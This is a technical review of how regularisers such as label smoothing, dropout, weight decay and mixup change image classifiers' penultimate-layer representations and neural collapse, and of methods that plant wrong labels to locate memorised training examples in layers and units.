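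Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two class scores reveals about which of 600 training images the network received. The estimate could range from 0 to ln 600 (6.4). Because the images came from two classes, it would be ln 2 (0.69) if the difference revealed only the image's class. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, which left it slightly above ln 2. This is strong evidence that the scores lost information, but weaker evidence about the penultimate layer, which has many directions that a single score difference doesn't capture. The clusters were tightest for training images. In the CIFAR-100 network, one class that formed a very tight cluster on training images spread towards the centre on validation images.

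### Nine training objectives compared

Kornblith, Chen and their co-authors measured these effects. They tuned the settings for each of nine objectives, then trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each one. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss, which converts the class scores to probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. The last column of the table shows how well a linear classifier recognised car models from the frozen penultimate activations.

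| Objective | What it does | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The usual loss | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | Softens the targets | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 |
| Sigmoid | Makes a yes-or-no decision for each class | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 |
| Dropout | Switches off penultimate units | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 |
| Score normalisation | Rescales the scores to a fixed length | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 |
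| Extra weight penalty | Adds weight decay to the final layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 |
| Score penalty | Penalises large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | Scores classes by angle | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | Sets a fixed target for each score | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 |

All eight alternatives increased class separation, and all except squared error significantly improved accuracy. The smallest increase in separation was 0.071 and the reported uncertainty is at most 0.0006, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the increases. The size of the increase depends on the distance used. With straight-line distance instead of angles, label smoothing raised separation only from 0.337 to 0.366, while dropout raised it to 0.452.

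Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between 18 networks, two per objective, to find where in the network the objectives' effects differ. Corresponding layers were similar across objectives through most of the network, with consistent differences only in the last third. The result also held for Inception v3. But CKA can miss changes in low-variance directions, so the early layers may differ in ways it didn't detect. All nine objectives act directly on the final layer or its inputs, which makes late changes likely, and a regulariser applied earlier could behave differently. Li (2026) conjectures in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* that disturbing shallow activations acts like altering the input, while disturbing deep ones acts like altering the class scores.

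### Sparser activations

Sparsity followed the same pattern across layers. The share of non-zero activations was similar for all objectives in the first three of four stages, then diverged. In the penultimate layer it was 92.8% for softmax and below 25% for score normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of label smoothing on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing cut the share of active units in the penultimate layer from 46.9% to 27.5%, while accuracy stayed slightly above 92%. These shares aren't comparable with those from the ResNet-50s, where the layer averages each map over all positions, so a channel counts as active if it responds anywhere in the image. The 4,096 units in the ResNet-20 are probably single positions in the maps, and single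 positions are more often inactive.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained networks on labels that changed at random with a small probability at each step. With a probability of 0.1, the share of active units on MNIST fell from 25% to 6%, and test error also fell. They prove that, for certain losses and a small enough learning rate, each step on a misclassified example shrinks the weights. This suggests how label noise can make units inactive, and completely random labels can make a whole layer inactive. A low share of active units may therefore mean that each unit responds to few images or that many units respond to none. Counting how many images activate each unit distinguishes the two. In the MNIST network, most units fired mainly for one digit, so its sparsity came at least partly from specialisation.

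### Separation helps the original classes and harms new ones

The more an objective separated the ImageNet classes, the worse its frozen features performed on other tasks. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on eight other datasets was −0.93. The objectives differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within cosine softmax. As they raised it from 0.01 to 0.08, separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 and accuracy at classifying car models fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% by a temperature of 0.04 and then levelled off. The temperature experiment is better evidence that separation, or something closely tied to it, harms transfer.

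A highly separated layer has discarded differences within classes that a new task may depend on. In a further test, the researchers trained a new classifier for the original 1,000 classes on the frozen features, using only 40,000 images. This time softmax features did worst, and more separated ones did better. Among the other datasets, slightly higher separation helped only on a collection of pet photographs, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

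When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the choice of objective made little difference. Average accuracy was 86.2% for softmax and 86.4% for the best alternative. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and the objectives had differed in those layers.

Squared error is an exception to the link between class separation and ImageNet accuracy. It produced by far the highest separation, 0.845, but its accuracy of 77.2% was not significantly better than softmax's 77.0%. Finding that a regulariser increased class separation therefore doesn't show that it improved accuracy.

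### AutoAugment improves accuracy without more separation

Kornblith and colleagues also trained networks with AutoAugment, the ready-made list of image alterations. They averaged the results over three networks per objective with AutoAugment and eight without.

| Objective | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Separation without | Separation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 77.7 | 0.349 | 0.353 |
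| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 78.5 | 0.427 | 0.432 |
| Score penalty | 77.7 | 78.3 | 0.601 | 0.595 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 78.3 | 0.641 | 0.632 |

For softmax, AutoAugment improved accuracy about as much as label smoothing did, but it raised separation by 0.004, compared with 0.071 for label smoothing. For two of the other objectives, AutoAugment slightly reduced separation. The researchers conclude that augmentation works through a different mechanism from changes to the final layer.

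The accuracy results support this, because label smoothing and dropout together improved accuracy no more than either did alone. On a held-out set of ImageNet images, accuracy was 79.9% for softmax, 80.4% with label smoothing, 80.3% with dropout and 80.3% with both. We would expect little extra gain from combining them if they do the same thing to a network. AutoAugment, in contrast, added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the accuracy of every objective in the table.

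The separation result covers only the penultimate layer, so there could still be a large change earlier in the network. Iceland and Kanan found that AutoAugment lowered average CKA in all four of their ResNets, and an earlier layer could have become more invariant without changing the final clusters. Separation can also stay the same if a layer suppresses one kind of variation within classes, such as colour, and amplifies another. The networks without AutoAugment already used random crops and flips, so the comparison is between standard and stronger augmentation. Measuring separation and invariance at every layer, with no augmentation as a third condition, would show more of augmentation's effect.

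### Neural collapse as an extreme of class separation

If training continues long after a network classifies its training images perfectly, the penultimate layer often approaches a simple arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It has four properties, known as NC1 to NC4:

1. All images of a class have the same activations.
2. The class averages are equally far from the overall average, and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible. For three classes this is a regular triangle, and for ten the angle is about 96 degrees.
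3. The last layer's weight vectors point in the same directions as the class averages.
4. The network always picks the class with the nearest average.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, score the first three as follows. $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the activations, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the K class means. Each column of $\bar H$ is one class's mean minus the overall mean, and each column of $W$ is one class's weight vector.

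$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \mathrm{NC3}=\left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{\bar H}{\|\bar H\|_F}\right\|_F,$$

$$\mathrm{NC2}=\left\|\frac{W^\top\bar H}{\|W^\top\bar H\|_F}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\Big(I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)\right\|_F.$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which here amounts to dividing by the variance between classes. All three scores are 0 in full collapse. NC1 is 0.22 for network E, 0.018 for F and 0 for G and H.

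The ImageNet networks were far from collapse because training stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy. NC1 was 21.2 for softmax, 9.7 for dropout and 9.0 for label smoothing. By this score, label smoothing groups the classes slightly more tightly than dropout, but class separation gives the opposite order. NC1 divides the spread within classes by the spread between class averages in each direction, so spread within classes counts heavily where the averages barely differ. The choice of score can therefore change which regulariser appears to cluster classes more tightly.

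Guo and colleagues trained ResNets for 800 epochs without augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a similar image dataset, STL-10. Label smoothing brought the networks closer to collapse, and did so faster. At equal NC1, it also gave a lower NC2, so the classes were more evenly arranged. This fits Müller and colleagues' argument, because the smoothed loss is lowest only when all the wrong classes have equal probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the even arrangement helps accuracy and that very low NC1 makes networks overconfident. Their experiments show that these things occur together, but not that one causes the other.

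*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared layers of a ResNet-18 and found that layers with lower NC1 were better for detecting unfamiliar images but worse for classifying them. In a small vision transformer, the average error on eight new datasets was 52.6% using a layer with an NC1 of 5.8 and 63.5% using a layer with an NC1 of 2.7.

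### Weight decay and the optimiser

Whether a network reaches neural collapse depends on weight decay and on how the optimiser applies it. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set up nearly 3,900 training runs with two architectures, three datasets and six optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Coupled weight decay adds its penalty to the gradient, so the optimiser processes the two together. Decoupled weight decay, used in the Adam variant AdamW, shrinks the weights separately.

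These are the final scores for a nine-layer ResNet trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images:

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues introduce a new score, NC0, because the other scores usually level off above zero, which leaves it unclear whether a network is collapsing. To compute NC0, they add up the last layer's weight vectors over all classes and divide the squared length of the sum by K. In full collapse the vectors cancel, so NC0 must approach zero.

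The predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do the targets, so the gradients for the class weight vectors add up to zero. Under SGD, the loss therefore can't change the sum of these vectors. Only weight decay can shrink it, so without weight decay NC0 stays constant. With decoupled decay $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the sum by $1-\eta\lambda$. For a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.0005, NC0 halves about every 14,000 steps.

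Coupled decay works faster because momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also accumulates the penalty. This probably explains why SGD with decoupled decay lagged behind in the table. Adaptive optimisers rescale the gradients, which then no longer sum to zero. For a simplified AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient, Zhao and colleagues prove that NC0 settles at a positive value, which rules out full collapse.

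AdamW still reduced NC1 by 97% from its initial value, so a researcher who measured only NC1 might conclude that the network had collapsed. Comparisons of regularisers should also keep the optimiser and its momentum fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that two runs differing only in momentum reached almost the same training loss but had considerably different collapse scores.

### What effective rank adds

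With K classes, full collapse leaves K − 1 directions, so a layer of 2,048 units trained on ten classes would have an effective rank of 9. A fall in effective rank during training may therefore reflect the same tightening of classes that class separation measures. But effective rank can also miss this tightening. Kornblith and colleagues found that the singular values of the penultimate activations didn't distinguish sigmoid from softmax networks, although the networks' class separation differed clearly. The singular values of the class averages did distinguish them.

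A low rank is also weak evidence that a network learned a simple solution. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) trained 2,268 networks on artificial tasks with ranks from 1 to 64. The lowest rank among a network's layers was almost uncorrelated with the rank of its task (0.008 for stable rank and 0.004 for effective rank). It depended on the network's depth and on how the layers transform their activations.

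### Mixup and the space between classes

*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined the last-layer activations of wide ResNets and vision transformers trained with mixup. Blends of two images from the same class gathered at the corners of the regular arrangement that neural collapse predicts. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the boundaries between classes, with the most even blends near the middle. In networks trained without mixup, the same blends filled the space between the classes with no clear order.

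The pattern depends on the loss function as well as on blending images and labels. Softmax cross-entropy produced the channels, but with squared error, a blend of 70% cat and 30% lorry lay at the corresponding point on a straight line between the two classes. Fisher and colleagues derived a similar arrangement by treating the activations as free variables and assuming that the weight vectors were already in their collapsed arrangement. The derived channels formed a hexagon that did not fully match the channels observed on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

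A class separation score on clean images would miss these channels because those images sit at the corners, so the reference inputs have to include blended images. The evidence for the channels comes mostly from plots of three classes at a time. The accuracy gains in the same study also need caution. Mixup raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.9% to 92.6%, but the network trained without mixup used the settings that had worked best with mixup.

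### Dropout and correlated hidden units

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to make units less dependent on one another. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, tested this idea mathematically in a network with one hidden layer. A fixed target network produces the labels, with some random noise added. In the simplest case the target has one hidden unit with weights $w^*$ and the trained network has two. Each trained unit's weights split into a part that follows the target and a part $\tilde w_i$ that comes from noise:

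$$w_i=R_i\,w^*+\tilde w_i,\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\tilde w_1\cdot\tilde w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}.$$

When the network adds up its units, unrelated noise parts partly cancel, while similar ones, which make $\tilde\Delta$ large, reinforce each other.

Without dropout, both units learn from every example and pick up the same noise. If each unit is active with probability $r$, it learns from a fraction $r$ of the examples, and both units learn from the same example a fraction $r^2$ of the time. For weights that start at zero, the correlation between the units early in training is therefore $r^2/r=r$. It is 1 without dropout and 0.5 when each unit is active half the time.

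Dropout also weakened each unit's alignment with the target, because the unit had fewer examples to learn from. The gain from independent noise outweighed this loss when the labels were noisy, and the best dropout rate rose with the label noise. But dropout gives no benefit early in training if the learning rate is also optimal. The theory assumes a fresh example at every step, so it doesn't cover networks that see the same images repeatedly.

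Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, seem to find the reverse, that dropout makes units more alike. For squared error and dropout in the last hidden layer, they show that dropout adds on average the penalty

$$R_1=\frac{1-p}{2np}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j\big\|W_j f_j(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $n$ the number of examples and $W_jf_j(x_i)$ the contribution of unit $j$ to the output for example $i$. Suppose the units must contribute 4 in total. One unit alone adds 16 to the sum of squares, while four units that contribute 1 each add only 4. The penalty is therefore smallest when many units share the work equally, and such units have input weights that point in the same direction. In experiments, dropout did make the input weights gather around a few directions. On 1,000 MNIST images, a network trained with this penalty instead of dropout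 reached about the same accuracy as one trained with dropout, over 88%, compared with 79% for a network with neither.

The two results are compatible if dropout makes units share useful signal but differ in their noise. Mori and Mignacco also find that, in networks with as many hidden units as the target, a high dropout rate stops units from specialising, so each follows the whole target instead of one part of it. This resembles the shared directions that Zhang and Xu found. The correlation between two units' activations mixes shared signal with shared noise, so it could rise or fall under dropout. To isolate the noise in a real network, one could compare how the units vary among images of the same class, although some of that variation is useful signal.

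*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) reports that in an MNIST network trained with dropout, smaller groups of units carried the information needed for the prediction than in one trained without it. Shared work among units may also explain this result, because a small group is enough if many units hold similar information.

Dropout's random updates may matter more than the missing activations. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) separated the two by applying dropout only when computing the activations or only when computing the gradients. Dropping gradients alone performed nearly as well as full dropout, while dropping activations alone didn't improve performance and sometimes hurt it. This fits Mori and Mignacco's account, in which units become independent because they learn from different examples.

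Leaving dropout on while recording activations would make the measured class separation too low. According to *Dropout Universality* (2026), switching off different units for each input pushes the representations of two inputs apart, even if they would otherwise match perfectly. Images of the same class would therefore look more scattered than they are.

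## Locating memorised training examples in layers and neurons

To test whether a regulariser made a network memorise less, researchers can plant wrong labels in the training set. If a photo of a cat is labelled "lorry", a network can learn that label only by memorising the photo. Researchers can then look for the layers and units that the answer depends on. This test is more direct than looking for tighter classes or fewer active units, which don't show that the network memorised less.

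### Planting wrong labels

The researcher picks perhaps 10% of the training images at random, changes their labels, and trains networks with and without the regulariser on the same altered set. Each network then classifies the relabelled images in evaluation mode, without augmentation. It has memorised an image if it gives the changed label, and has used the pattern in the rest of the data if it gives the true one.

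The new labels should always be wrong, because drawing them at random from all the classes leaves some images with their true label. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) note in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that, with such random draws, a nominal corruption of 20% changes only 18% of the labels in a ten-class dataset.

Networks classify many images with planted wrong labels correctly early in training and learn the wrong labels later, so a regulariser that only slows training can appear to prevent memorisation. Plotting accuracy on the planted labels over the whole run, for several seeds, shows whether memorisation was still lower by the end of the run or was only delayed.

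### Planted labels become visible in late layers

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels shuffled and no regulariser. They then grouped the activations for the images with shuffled labels, once by shuffled label and once by true label.

For each grouping they calculated the layer's manifold capacity. The images of each class form a cloud of points, and the clouds are split at random into two groups. The capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension at which a flat boundary can usually still separate the two groups. With 50 images per class, it can't fall below about 0.04, the value for clouds with no common structure.

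At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true-label clouds were as easy to separate as those of test images, while the separability of the planted-label clouds was close to the minimum. By the end of training, the planted-label clouds had become much easier to separate in the last layers, and the true-label clouds had become harder to separate. The early layers had hardly changed.

Stephenson and colleagues then tried layer rewinding, which resets one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. They concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the later layers.

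The late layers keep some information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe that models each class as a flat subspace of activations and assigns an image to the class whose subspace is at the smallest angle to the image's activations. On MNIST with 80% nominal corruption, a fully connected network classified 34% of the test images correctly. The probe reached over 80% accuracy on the later layers, although it used the same corrupted labels.

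Their follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), tracked the probe during training. The probe's accuracy mostly rose with the network's, then fell less than the network's after memorisation began. In many cases, replacing the network's final-layer weights with those of a linear probe improved its test accuracy without further training. Much of the lost accuracy in those networks therefore came from how the final layer used the activations.

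The untrained baseline matters here too, because in some early layers of a ResNet-18, with 16,384 activations per image, the subspace probe beat the network's best test accuracy at high corruption before any training.

### Which layers does a memorised answer need?

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about depth. They mislabelled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photos of house numbers), trained two ResNets and a vision transformer, and then looked for memorisation with three methods.

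Gradient accounting measures how strongly the clean and the mislabelled images each push on a layer's weights during training. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images mislabelled, the mislabelled images contributed about as much as all the clean images together, and no layer differed markedly from the others. The two groups also pushed the weights in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity between their gradients below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels.

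This is weak evidence about where the network stored the labels. The total gradient was much smaller than either group's gradient, so the two must have been nearly equal in length and opposite in direction. That near-cancellation could produce the pattern in every layer, wherever the labels were stored.

Layer rewinding resets one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding any of the final layers had little effect on accuracy on the mislabelled images. That accuracy had stayed below 20% until epoch 30, so rewinding should have erased many of the memorised labels if the final layers held them. The layers that did reduce accuracy when rewound varied with the architecture, and rewinding them also reduced accuracy on clean images.

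Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining test. They reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again predicted nearly all the planted labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the labels.

A failure in this test is harder to interpret. In one layer of an MNIST network, accuracy on the planted labels passed 70% during retraining and then ended below 10%. Retraining can find a solution that doesn't use the information in the other layers, so the low final accuracy doesn't prove that this layer had stored the labels.

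The studies also rewound different networks and measured different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues checked whether rewinding restored test accuracy in a VGG-16 trained on 50% shuffled labels for up to 1,000 epochs. Maini and colleagues trained networks on 10% wrong labels for 50 epochs and checked whether they still predicted those labels after rewinding. The networks in Maini and colleagues' study also have connections that carry activations around each block, which may make them less dependent on any single layer.

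Even within one network, analysing activations and analysing weights can lead to different conclusions. In the VGG-16, the early layers' activations settled first but their weights settled last. An early layer might detect a detail unique to one photo, and a late layer might attach the label "lorry" to it. Grouping activations by planted label would then point to the late layer, even though the network needs both layers to produce the label. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) still reports no consensus on which parts of a network memorise.

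### About five channels per wrong label

Maini and colleagues next searched for the units that the network's answer for each image depends on. They used gradients to find the unit that mattered most for that image's label and least for the average training image, set its activation to zero, and repeated the search until the answer changed. In convolutional layers, a unit was a whole channel. They averaged the network's output over five noisy copies of the image to avoid exploiting tiny weaknesses around one exact input.

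In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the prediction for an image required removing an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones. For over 90% of the mislabelled images, fewer than ten removals were enough. Accuracy on other images was about 10% higher after removing the units for mislabelled images than after removing those for clean images. The critical units were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

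A low count can also result from a small gap between the network's two highest class scores. A cat labelled "lorry" still has the features of a cat, so the network may score "lorry" only slightly above the next class, and a small disturbance would be enough to change the prediction. Comparing clean and mislabelled images with the same gap would show how much of the difference in counts remains. Comparisons of regularisers need the same check, because label smoothing and weight decay change those gaps.

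Two later studies extend the idea to minority examples, such as a photograph of a waterbird on land, that break a common but irrelevant pattern in the data. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) added noise to the one, two or three most critical units and found that these units contributed more than others to memorising minority examples. The units were spread over several early layers, not confined to the last few. *FairDropout* (2025) uses a form of dropout that Maini and colleagues designed to confine memorisation to known units.

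### Dropout tied to examples

In example-tied dropout, a fixed share of each layer's units is always active. Each training image also has its own small set of additional units, which are active only when that image comes up in training. The shared units receive updates from every image and the additional units from only a few, so information about one image can easily accumulate in the additional ones. After training, the researcher switches all the additional units off.

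| Dataset | Units | Clean training images (%) | Planted labels (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 99.9 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared only | 90.8 | 3.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | All | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | Shared only | 99.2 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | All | 99.9 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| SVHN | Shared only | 95.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 |

Random guessing among ten classes would reproduce about 10% of the planted labels. The lower values suggest that, without the additional units, the networks usually gave the true class instead. Most of the clean images they then misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset.

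The experiment shows that training can direct memorisation into chosen units, but not that ordinary training keeps it separate. With ordinary dropout at a matching setting, a ResNet-9 still fit 99.5% of the planted labels in CIFAR-10, so dropout doesn't guarantee against memorisation.

### Giving every image a second, random label

Using planted labels to measure memorisation changes how the network trains. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the real labels and giving every training image an additional random one. A linear classifier attached to a layer learns to predict the random labels, but its gradients don't reach the network. The classifier's accuracy shows how easily the layer's activations identify individual training images.

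The ImageNet experiment used 100,000 random labels, so guessing would be right 0.001% of the time. In a vision transformer, the classifier's accuracy reached about 70% by the end of training. Accuracy was almost zero after the first of the 12 blocks and higher in the deeper ones. The classifier also failed on an untrained network, so it wasn't simply memorising the images itself. In a language model that sorted questions by topic, accuracy instead peaked at the seventh of 12 layers.

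Dropout, weight decay, label smoothing and Mixup all lowered this accuracy in a network trained on CIFAR-100, but Mixup left substantial memorisation even at high strength. To check the measure, Becker and colleagues replaced 10% of ImageNet's labels with wrong ones and varied dropout, weight decay and label smoothing. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell along with accuracy on the random ones, and strong weight decay brought both close to zero. A regulariser can therefore reduce memorisation considerably, but the amount depends on its strength, the network and the data.

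A planted label tests whether the network gives an answer it could only have learned from the labelled image, while a random label tests whether a layer's activations distinguish the image from others, whether or not the network uses this to answer. Label smoothing packs the activations for images of the same class together, which would make the images harder to tell apart even if the network's answers stayed the same.

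Another established score compares how often networks classify an image correctly when trained with and without it. On CIFAR-100, this score's correlation with random-label accuracy was only 0.08. Researchers who claim that a regulariser reduced memorisation should therefore state which measure they used.

Becker and colleagues also turned the method into a regulariser by penalising the network when the random-label classifier succeeded. Applying the penalty to the transformer's last layer reduced memorisation there and in the two layers before it, but increased it in layers 2 to 6. Someone who measured only the last layer would have missed the increase. The result also complicates the dispute about depth, because where memorisation occurs can depend on the regulariser.

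### Periodic units in an arithmetic network

In most networks, nobody knows in advance what a unit that generalises should look like. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, chose a task for which the solution is known. The network adds two numbers $m$ and $n$ and gives the remainder after division by $p=97$, so 60 and 50 make 13. One hidden layer of 500 units can solve this with weights that rise and fall like waves. The score for a candidate answer $q$ is then approximately

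$$f_q(m,n)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi}{p}\,\sigma_k\,(m+n-q)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units and $\sigma_k$ the frequency of unit $k$. For the right answer every cosine equals 1. For other answers the cosines largely cancel.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how close a unit is to a single wave. A Fourier transform splits the unit's weights into frequencies with strengths $\tilde u_i$, and

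$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_i|\tilde u_i|^4}{\big(\sum_i|\tilde u_i|^2\big)^2}.$$

The IPR is 1 if all the strength is in one frequency, 1/4 if it is spread equally over four, and about 0.01 if it is spread equally over all 97. Doshi and colleagues average the ratio over the unit's weights for $m$, for $n$ and for the output. The score uses weights, but the first-layer weights here also describe the unit's response, because each number has its own input, and the weight on that input is exactly what the number adds to the unit.

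The network was trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums, with random answers for 35% of the training sums. Without regularisation, it learned both the rule and the corrupted answers, reaching close to 100% accuracy on the training and test sums. Its units fell into two groups, one with a high inverse participation ratio (IPR) and one with a low IPR.

Removing units one at a time showed what each group did. Removing those with the lowest IPR first reduced accuracy on the corrupted answers, while accuracy on the test sums stayed high. When the units with the highest IPR were removed first, the network lost the rule but kept the corrupted answers. This is much stronger evidence than the existence of the two groups alone, because it shows that the rule and the memorised answers depended on different units.

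Weight decay shifted the units towards high IPR. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the corrupted answers. At 15, it memorised almost none and gave the correct sums instead. At 20, it learned the rule but then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

Dropout also replaced low-IPR units with high-IPR ones. The rule needs at most 49 frequencies, so many of the 500 units can share a frequency, and losing one unit does little harm. If a memorised answer depends on a few particular units, no others can replace them. Batch normalisation reduced memorisation by weakening the output of low-IPR units while leaving them in place, so counting those units would not have revealed its effect.

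### Why the ratio doesn't carry over to photographs

The IPR works because periodic weights solve this task. No known frequency corresponds to recognising a dog, so a low IPR in an image classifier would not show whether it had memorised its training examples. Even on the same arithmetic task, the effects of regularisers depended on the architecture. Doshi and colleagues found that in a small transformer and a deeper network, only weight decay removed memorisation completely, while dropout mostly left the networks unable to learn either the rule or the corrupted answers.

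Memorised examples in natural data also share features with the other examples. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on short stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In a second version, random strings accompanied the repeated stories. After training, they tried to remove the memorised text by switching off the units that seemed responsible. One method worked very well for the random strings but poorly for the natural stories, and removing the natural stories damaged the model's general ability more.

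A wrong label on a photo is more like a random string than a natural story, so planted labels may make memorisation look more localised than it usually is. Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests on correctly labelled but atypical images. Each layer they retrained on only typical images recovered full accuracy on the atypical ones, so memorisation of natural examples was even harder to assign to a layer.

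### Removing single units

Much of the earlier work compared training conditions without looking for particular examples. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues used ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation, usually at zero, and measuring the loss of accuracy. They found that networks that relied less on single units, or on single directions in activation space, generalised better. Batch normalisation discouraged this reliance. According to Doshi and colleagues' summary of the result, dropout in effect made the network smaller but did not stop it relying on a few directions.

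Morcos and colleagues also measured class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the rest. Selective units were no more important than others, and in the CIFAR-10 networks they tended to be less important (the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43).

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) seems to contradict the result for dropout. In its experiment, dropout switched off half the channels of one convolutional layer at random during training. Removing any single channel from the trained network then harmed performance on the class it affected most far less than in a network trained without dropout. The paper concludes that dropout spreads information about each class across the layer.

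The two findings can both be true, because a network with several copies of a feature can still work after losing any one of them, but not after losing them all. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this redundancy makes single-unit ablation misleading, and describes a study in which removing units cumulatively reversed the conclusion about selectivity. When comparing regularisers, it is safer to remove growing sets of units and plot accuracy separately for planted, clean and test images. A drop confined to the planted images is evidence of memorisation, which overall accuracy would not distinguish from damage to useful features.

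### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues tried to identify what single units respond to by comparing the image regions where a unit responds strongly with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures and so on. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the regions overlapped enough. Networks trained from different random initialisations had similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and batch normalisation reduced interpretability considerably.

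In the 2018 ablation experiment, by contrast, dropout greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. The difference is probably because that experiment applied dropout to the layer whose units it examined, while AlexNet, the usual baseline, applies it only in later layers.

Fewer detectors don't necessarily mean less information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) suggests that batch normalisation makes it easy for training to rotate the axes of activation space, so that a concept is represented by a mixture of units instead of a single one. A linear probe could still find it. Detector counts also don't measure memorisation, since a texture detector may respond to thousands of images.

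### Can activations reveal overfitting without a test set?

In a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, entrants devised measures to predict how trained networks would rank by generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, hoped that a reliable measure would also help to explain why deep learning works. Entrants could develop their measures on four sets of networks, and the organisers judged the measures on four others.

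According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the score measured how much an entry revealed about the generalisation gap once the training settings were known. This was stricter than a simple correlation, because an entry couldn't win just by reflecting the fact that, say, wider networks do better.

The winning entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), scored how invariant a network's internal representations were and how well they untangled the classes, which is related to class separation. Activations on training data therefore carry information about test performance. But a measure that ranks many networks well can still give the wrong answer when comparing one network trained with and without dropout. The networks trained with squared error showed that high class separation doesn't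 always bring higher accuracy.

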